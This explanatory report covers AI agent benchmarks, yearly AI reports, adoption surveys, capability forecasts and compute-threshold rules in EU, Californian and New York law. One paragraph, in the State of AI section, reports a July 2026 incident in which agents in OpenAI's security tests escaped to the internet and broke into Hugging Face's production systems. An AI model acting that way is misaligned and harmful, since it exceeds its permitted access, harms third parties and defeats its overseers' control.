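The second explanation can account for the whole difference under simple assumptions. If coding originally took about 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while leaving every other step unchanged, releases would rise by 30%. Even if coding took no time, releases could rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks agents automate least will take up more of its researchers' effort and limit further progress.

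## Annual reports and questionnaires

Most people see figures like these in surveys, a term that covers both reports that compile other people's results and questionnaires that ask people what they do or expect. A report can reproduce a number without its unit or date, and a questionnaire's results can be accurate for its respondents but misleading about everyone else.

### The AI Index 2026

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Most scores in the 2026 edition's chapter on technical performance come from leaderboards that other organisations maintain. Many of these results run to February 2026 and a few to March, but the series for GAIA stops in September 2025.

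The table shows the main changes for agents. The last column is calculated and gives the fall in the failure rate.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | People | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | about 12% (undated) | 66.3% | 72% | 62% |
| WebArena | about 15% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) | 78% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) | – | 72% |
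| MLE-bench | about 17% (2024) | 64.4% (early 2026) | – | 57% |
| Cybench | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) | – | 92% |
| τ-bench | – | 70.2% (early 2026) | – | – |

MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. It compares an agent's entry with the human leaderboard and medal thresholds. Stanford HAI cautions that contest problems are more structured than most real data science.

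Cybench has 40 security exercises, including breaking codes and exploiting websites. The first people to solve each one took between two minutes and almost 25 hours, a range that Stanford HAI says gives the benchmark a very high difficulty ceiling. But the best agent solved 93% of the tasks, leaving only about three unsolved.

Press accounts of the same figures disagree because of the starting dates. The chapter's highlights mention OSWorld's rise in a sentence about progress in 2025, which suggests that it took a year. However, the chart begins in 2024 and the text gives no date for the 12%, so the 54-point rise may have taken two years, which would halve the rate.

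Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025, so the 20% listed for February 2025 can't come from a test run that month. It probably belongs to a model released in February and tested later. If so, the series is still useful for showing how much better a model from early 2026 is than one from early 2025.

Stanford HAI calls Cybench's improvement the steepest in its section on agents. It is the largest rise, but GAIA scores rose faster, from about 20% to 74.5% in eight months, or 6.8 points a month. Cybench scores rose 78 points, which is 6 points a month even if the rise took only 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026.

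The edition's summary is that agents fail about one attempt in three. This fits the results on OSWorld, τ-bench and MLE-bench, but not Cybench. The figure describes the leading agents on structured tests, so a company should not expect the same failure rate from an ordinary agent on its own work.

### "Close to 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

The edition reports that performance on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. The sentence accompanies a chart of scores relative to a human baseline, on which 100% means equal to people rather than all tasks solved. According to the same passage, models were still below that baseline.

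Claude Opus 4.5 is first on the chapter's own leaderboard, with 76.8% of the tasks solved. Both figures could be right if the human baseline is a little under 80%, but that baseline would need explaining, because the benchmark has no measured success rate for people.

OpenAI's audit, published in the last month that many of the Index's results cover, makes the literal reading even less plausible. OpenAI found 82 tasks faulty, and a model that solved close to 100% would have to pass most of them, which would suggest leaked answers more than skill.

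The chapter also gives two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, 77.2% in a timeline of model releases and 71.4% on the leaderboard. Every model on the leaderboard ran in the same simple harness, while the timeline's figure probably comes from Anthropic.

A figure about faulty benchmarks may have changed meaning in a similar way. According to the highlights, a review found that up to 42% of questions were invalid, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The axis of the chart behind this claim is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If the term has that meaning here, reviewers found 21 invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious, and the rate for all of GSM8K would be much lower than 42%.

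### How quickly the editions aged

The 2025 edition put the best SWE-bench score of 2024 at 71.7%, up from 4.4% a year earlier. The 71.7% was OpenAI's own result for o3, which it had announced but not yet released. The 2026 edition gives about 60% for 2024. That cannot be the o3 result, even expressed as a share of a human baseline, because the baseline cannot exceed 100% and the share would therefore be at least 71.7%. The two editions' figures therefore do not form one series.

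The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to 38.3% between the editions. In the 2025 edition, about 97 points separated the top four models on Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. By March 2026 the gap was under 25 points, small enough for a single new release to reorder the ranking.

The 2026 edition became outdated just as quickly. It reports that agents scored six points below people on OSWorld, but GPT-5.4, released in March, passed the human level on desktop tasks. By June OpenAI had reported 91.9% on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, nearly 15 points above the Index's figure, though that run used several agents at once. The chapter also says that FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, was designed to stay difficult, and it reports a best score of 31.3%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated in September.

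An annual compilation is still useful for looking back, because it puts benchmarks side by side and names the leaderboard behind each chart, but it is a poor source for what the best agent can do now. For current results, readers can follow the chapter's links to the leaderboards, most of which are still updated.

### The State of AI Report 2026

*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the ninth yearly edition, came out on 8 October 2026, about seven months after the last results in the AI Index. Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, says that much of the work is deciding which developments deserve attention.

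That choice matters because he invests in the field he covers. He names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as investments when he discusses robots, and the protein-design company Profluent when he discusses biology. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an account of the 2025 edition, notes that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. Readers can discount passages about the investments he names, but they can't tell from those disclosures which competing work he left out.

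Much of the edition's evidence on agents comes from other sources, including the GLM-5.1 harness study and Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads. Benaich also cites an Epoch AI estimate, based on five benchmarks, that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold in a year, to 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴). Agents call a model many times per task, so lower prices make more tasks worth giving them even if their abilities don't improve.

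Benaich's example of agents in research is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment on one GPU and keeps the change if it helps. It can run up to 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. Benaich calls this useful but says that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained self-improvement without people. That fits METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents mostly tried small variations.

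The report also covers a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal security tests reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. No benchmark was designed to measure this behavior, and success rates on security exercises give little idea of what hundreds of agents might do together when a task has no honest solution.

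Benaich's personal impressions are weaker evidence. He found Claude Opus 5 worse than Opus 4.6, and Opus 5.5 good again. Yet Opus 5 had the highest score on a leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 3.0. He may be right about his own work, since a model can improve at command-line tasks and get worse at something an investor needs, but one user's impressions aren't enough to establish that this happened.

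### A scorecard that its authors grade

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with forecasts for the following year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial outcomes and three misses, a success rate of 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit for partial outcomes.

Three of the ten concerned agents directly:

| Forecast from 2025 | Grade | Stated reason |
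|---|---|---|
| A major retailer makes over 5% of its online sales through agents' purchases, and spending on advertising to agents reaches $5 billion | Miss | Neither threshold established |
| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis to paper | Partial | Three groups reported discoveries, but no broad agreement on their significance |
| A cyberattack using deepfakes or agents triggers the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | Partial | The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but no attack-triggered debate established |

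The third grade looks generous. The forecast named a cause and an event, and the report established neither, only a debate on a related subject. The wording of the second forecast is a problem because the grader has to decide what counts as "meaningful".

Since 2018 the authors have graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial outcomes and 23 misses. State of AI Report (2026), a separate page on the method, advises readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion and states that the authors never edit a forecast's wording after publication. The scorecard contains an apparent exception, a forecast about a large AI company acquiring a maker of chips for running models. A note says that the 2024 edition "broadened" it to cover a company that builds such a chip, and the authors graded it a hit. They graded a forecast about an election-related investigation as partial, commenting "Not yet,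 but there's still time".

Readers can use the published reasons to regrade the list, which few yearly forecasts allow. The 2025 forecasts did worse than usual. Of the 59 earlier forecasts, 31 (53%) were full hits. If each of the ten new ones had had the same chance, two or fewer hits would occur only about 4% of the time. The 2025 forecasts may have been harder, or the grading stricter.

The nine forecasts for 2027 include two useful tests of agents. In one, an agent works for a customer for a month and halves its failure rate on new tasks without a new model. In the other, an autonomous team of AI systems sets its own research agenda and beats human-led model research given equal time and compute. A third forecast, "AGI 2027", gives only a deadline, although the method page says every forecast also has a named event and a threshold.

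### Two reports that count other things

The International AI Safety Report 2026, released in February, summarises published research for policymakers on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It includes no original tests, so its figures for agents have the same weaknesses as the benchmarks and time horizons they are based on. It contributes an account of where a large group of experts agrees and disagrees.

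The 2025 AI Agent Index, the latest edition, came out in February 2026 and covers 30 agent products. For each one, the researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers to fill in 45 fields on topics such as design, abilities and safety testing.

An empty field in this index means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run a safety test and kept the result private. The index therefore measures openness, and its main finding is that most developers disclose little about safety. Its size does not track the size of the market, since the number of agents fell from 67 in the first edition to 30 because the selection was narrower.

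### How many companies use agents

Questionnaires collect data on adoption, which benchmarks do not measure. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, during which the question did not change.

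Company size can explain why the figure for scaling agents is higher than the figure for using AI at all, even though agents are only one form of AI. McKinsey's figure covers large companies, while most firms in the country are small.

An invented economy shows how much this can matter. It has ten large firms with 1,000 employees each and 990 small firms with ten employees each. Suppose 80% of the large firms and 20% of the small ones use AI:

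| Method of counting | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Large firms only | 80% |
| All firms, each counted once | 21% |
| All firms, weighted by number of employees | 50% |

All three figures are correct. The second measures how many businesses have adopted AI, and the third measures how many people work for a business that has. Even the third does not give the share of people who use AI themselves, since an employer may provide AI to only one department.

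Answers also depend on how a survey words its questions. Suppose ten programmers at a company use a coding agent and nobody else there uses AI. A manager would answer yes if asked whether the company uses AI, but might answer no if asked whether it uses AI to produce its goods or services, if the programmers only maintain its payroll system. Whether the company is "scaling" agents depends on whether the manager thinks ten people count as scale. A manager who answered no last year could answer yes this year even if nothing at the company has changed, because people now talk about agents more.

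The Census comparison is valuable because the question was the same both times, so a change of wording cannot explain the four-point rise. McKinsey's 13-point rise is probably too large to be chance, because its standard error would be about three points if 500 large companies had answered each year. But that calculation assumes that similar companies answered both times.

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as the year before. The size of the effect may still have changed, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% counts as a yes in both years. But the unchanged share suggests that the spread of agents had not yet brought measurable profits from AI to many companies that lacked them before.

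Benaich attributes much of the gap between people who get a lot from AI and those who get little to whether they know how to set it up, which he calls a "human skill issue". The flat 37% fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with agents being too unreliable for the work, or with gains being too recent to show in the accounts. A trial that gave similar companies the same agents, but trained the staff at only half of them, could separate the effect of skill from these other explanations.

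He also cites OpenAI's finding that Codex use is growing fastest among people who are not developers, such as lawyers and recruiters, and notes in his chart title that they started from a low level. If use in a legal department rises from 1% to 4%, it quadruples. A rise from 40% to 60% among programmers is growth of only half, but it adds 20 percentage points, compared with three for the lawyers.

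Surveys by companies that sell agents call for more caution. Anthropic, which has published one, gains if buyers believe that agents will benefit them. The results can be biased even if such a company reports every answer faithfully, because firms that benefit from agents may be more likely to reply. If 30% of all firms benefit, and those firms are three times as likely to reply as the rest, 56% of the replies will report a benefit. OpenAI's survey of what its own researchers would give up to keep their agents is an extreme case, because the respondents build the product.

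### What researchers expect, and how the question changes it

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues to forecast when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chance that machines could do the same in every occupation reached 50% only by 2116.

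An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event should not come later than the first. The 69-year gap comes from how people respond to the questions' wording. The forecasts also changed quickly. In a survey one year earlier, the forecast for the question about tasks was 2060. Nobody can check dates this distant yet, and answers that depend so much on wording are a weak basis for planning.

Short-range forecasts with a numerical outcome are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts expected the best 80% time horizon measured by METR to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, for Claude Mythos Preview.

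The panel's forecast would be right only if the horizon grew by just 10% in the rest of the year. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of December. It may already have passed the panel's forecast by May, because Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours.

More recent evidence is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that account, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 3.6 hours with a slope of 0.4. Both exceed the panel's 3.4 hours.

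So the panel was probably too cautious, though it is uncertain by how much. The November results also come from a new set of tasks, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper says these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave enough detail about her forecast to make its errors easy to examine. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, she chose 24 hours as her median. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40.

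Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) replaced this with a guess of over 100 hours. METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take that number literally, because its interval was wide, and relied more on the individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

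She also considered work outside the suite, where agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to new software, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had unusually exact specifications, so she treated them as an upper guide rather than as typical work. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

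If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the January median was too low, although 40 hours is at the edge of the range she gave. The March guess may prove somewhat high, because at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours for a model released in early September would become about 85 hours by the end of December. "About a working week" is too vague to show whether the best model will be above or below 100 hours.

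There may also be no good way to settle it. Cotra doubts that the time horizon keeps its meaning for very long tasks. Many long projects may be collections of shorter ones that people can work on separately. In a month of work on an online shop, for example, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock list. An hour spent debugging one fault can't be usefully divided this way, because each step depends on the one before.

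If that were entirely true, agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, so the method could work for a surprising number of software projects.

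A colleague of hers has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year and a team a month would then count as a month. This would shorten the measured length of work that divides easily, but a year of work on a single mathematical conjecture would still count as most of a year.

### One forecast, two verdicts

Forecasts of AI's effect on research also seem to have been too low, at least for one company. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times at Anthropic, but the estimate allowed for 1.3 and included causes other than AI, which makes it less certain that the forecasts were too low.

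Two assessments of the scenario *AI 2027* reached opposite conclusions in the same month. thezvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam finds that the scenario exaggerates the tasks agents can do at work by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because thezvi compares the scenario with the speed of AI research at Anthropic, while Naam compares it with the length of task that OpenAI's agents finish 80% of the time.

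The scenario assumes that research speeds up because agents can do long tasks. If METR and Naam are both roughly correct, research can speed up while agents are still unreliable on tasks of less than an hour. People would then get the benefit by checking and correcting the agents' work, as they did in many of OpenAI's successful sessions. A forecaster who predicts only task length could therefore be badly wrong about the pace of research, and one who predicts only the pace could be wrong about how much supervision agents need.

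## Compute thresholds in law and how compute is counted

Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra duties. They use training compute so that regulators can learn about a powerful model before its release, since benchmarks, time horizons and records of use all need a finished model. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26 FLOP.

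### Why regulators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. Part of their case is that a developer can estimate the compute before a large training run starts, because it has to reserve chips for the run. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and the total grows with the number of chips and weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works, which makes a large run hard to hide.

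Training compute also tracks general capability. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which relate the compute used to train a model to how well it predicts its data, and models that predict better tend to be capable of a broader range of tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it, and more people are likely to rely on it. A developer could stay below a threshold by training for less time, but the model would usually be weaker and so less worrying. Rules based on compute thresholds mostly don't apply to small companies, because they can't afford that much compute.

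Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

A compute threshold captures some models that pose little danger and misses some dangerous ones that use less compute. It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper computing brings smaller companies above a fixed threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. The researcher Sara Hooker, whose criticism Heim and Koessler discuss,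 doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and expects thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to its risks than compute, but nobody can run those tests or count the model's users before it exists. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise gives ease of use as the main reason for choosing compute, because it can identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

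### The thresholds and their duties

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack |
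| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Published July 2025, not binding | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Over a third of the original model's training compute | Published July 2025, not binding | The company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties for the modification |
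| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Notify the government, report on the security of the weights, share the results of safety tests |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report and report critical incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
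| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |

A provider can contest the European presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts. It can attach evidence to the notification, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept existing safeguards as an argument.

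A model seeking exemption is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so exemption gets easier for a model of a given size as the field advances. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and led the field in 2023, but a new model of that ability would have a reasonable case for exemption now. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

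The act defines a general-purpose model only in words, so the 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the guidelines. The figure is an indicator, and a model's actual abilities can override it. For instance, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not qualify as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the sampled models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

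The one-third rule applies when one company modifies another's model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. This can make the limit much lower. If the original model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25, but a company that cannot find out or estimate that figure must use 3.3 × 10^24, just over a quarter as much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifications above the limit as exceptional. The original developer cannot apply the rule to its own later training, because all of that training counts as part of the same model.

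The Commission began using its enforcement powers soon after it got them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety and outside evaluation, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

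US states have taken up the 10^26 figure since President Trump revoked the federal order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies as soon as a developer begins training a model that it intends to take above the threshold. Any such developer, even a start-up with little revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers some harms specific to agents, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion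 in damage.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR reference for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to Californian and EU law.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original defined a large developer as one whose spending on compute exceeded $100 million, and it also covered smaller models trained on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for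 a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York measures, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, because all focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Their compute thresholds may differ.

### Two ways to count the operations

A developer that knows the size of its model and of its training data can count operations directly. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute *C* is therefore roughly:

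*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute. If the model in the example had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, using that number in the formula would wrongly give 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. The formula also leaves out the extra operations needed for very long inputs.

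The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. If 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

Both results are hundreds of times the European indicator for general-purpose models (10^23 FLOP) and several times the 10^25 threshold, but below 10^26. A developer of either model would have systemic-risk duties under EU law, but no duties under the Californian or New York law unless it also had a larger model. The same 20,000 chips would take about three and a half hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, two weeks to reach 10^25 and 145 days to reach 10^26.

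If the two calculations described the same run, their results would be too far apart, because the hardware figure is 73% higher and the Commission expects an estimate to be accurate to within 30%. The gap could come from an error in utilisation, which would have to be 23% instead of 40% for the figures to match, or from work that the chips did but the formula leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by having chips repeat earlier calculations instead of storing the results, and the Commission lets them leave these repeats out of the count.

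The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that switches to less precise arithmetic can train faster on the same chips, but this does not reduce its operation count.

### What counts towards the total

The laws differ most in how detailed they are. The EU guidelines list many kinds of computation, while California's law gives one general rule and a few examples.

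| Computation | EU, towards 10^25 | California, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not specified |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not specified |
| Failed experiments | Does not count if only people learned from them | Not specified |
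| Training a separate reward model | Does not count | Not specified |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not specified |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Does not count | Not specified |
| Running the model for users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

New York's total covers the original training run and any later training or fine-tuning, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. It should therefore include reinforcement learning too. The 10^23 indicator is narrower than the 10^25 threshold because it counts only computation that directly changes the model's parameters.

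Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how synthetic data (text or other material generated by a model) is counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model of the same size then generates 5 × 10^12 tokens of synthetic text, and the developer keeps the best tenth for further training. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^24 FLOP, and training on the tenth that was kept takes 3 × 10^23. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer published all the synthetic text, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24. Both totals are so close to the threshold that an estimate within the permitted 30% error could fall on either side.

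Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe the effect of pretraining compute, so a total that includes other kinds has no empirical basis. Among the models they knew of, fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Fine-tuning compute is also hard to measure because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

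This figure, like the similar one from Davidson and colleagues, predates large-scale training of agents. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model would exceed California's threshold under the law's own counting method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

The compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law do not count tools, the harness or the inference compute that customers use. A developer can therefore give a finished model a browser, a better memory or ten times as many attempts without increasing the compute that counts toward the thresholds. Inference counts only when it is part of training, such as when a model generates private synthetic data. Under the European Commission's rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would also seem to cover a model's attempts at tasks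 during reinforcement learning. The Commission's examples do not show whether the compute used to run the sandboxes counts.

Adding customers' inference to the total would require a way to convert between training and inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that this conversion could vary by task. Elsewhere in the European rules, the Commission does consider tools, advising a provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk to describe the model's expected tool use.

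### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count is a minimum for December 2026. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and its plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, and some could also exceed 10^26.

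Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer has disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute is known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Claude 3 Opus, listed at 1.6 × 10^25, would fall below the EU threshold if its estimate were 2.2 times the true figure.

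The method is also of little use for recent models. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, because they use extra compute when they answer, and a high score might come from that compute rather than from more training. As more models work this way, outsiders depend more on what developers disclose.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would pass 10^26:

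| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast counts training runs, so several versions built on one pretrained model count as one. A law may therefore apply to more products than the forecast suggests.

Its earliest prediction, ten models by 2026, looks too high. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, although developers may have trained others without disclosing the compute. Checking the prediction for the start of 2027 requires a count that includes models released in 2026.

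*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counted 33 in mid-2025, so reaching that range would take growth of about 38% to 89% a year, though the two sources may not count exactly the same kinds of model. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. This points to rapid growth, but it is also a forecast.

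A fixed threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, or tenfold in 20 months. At that rate, if the largest model of its day only just crossed the threshold, the largest model 20 months later would use ten times as much training compute.

Governments and experts have pressed the European Commission to update its compute threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's *Article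 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still gives 10^25.

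## What training compute does and does not say about agents

A compute threshold works as a filter only if the models above it tend to be more capable than the models below it. For predicting text, scaling laws establish this relation. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, closely follows a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*P*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*P* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and researchers fit the remaining constants to results from models of different sizes. A larger model shrinks the middle term and more text shrinks the last one, so extra compute lowers the loss, though by less each time. *E* is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is never fully predictable.

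The formula predicts loss, which doesn't directly measure whether an agent can fix a bug or issue a refund. The main evidence linking training compute to agents' abilities is that the two have grown at similar rates. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, and METR's 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold a year across all models since 2019. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute went with a horizon about eight times as long. But training methods, data and harnesses also improved in those years, so the similar rates don't show how much of the gain came from compute.

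### Where the relation breaks

The match is worse for recent models. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's corrected horizon grew about 5.9-fold a year. If training compute was still growing fourfold a year, each tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a horizon about 19 times as long. Epoch AI finds that growth in its capabilities index sped up in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

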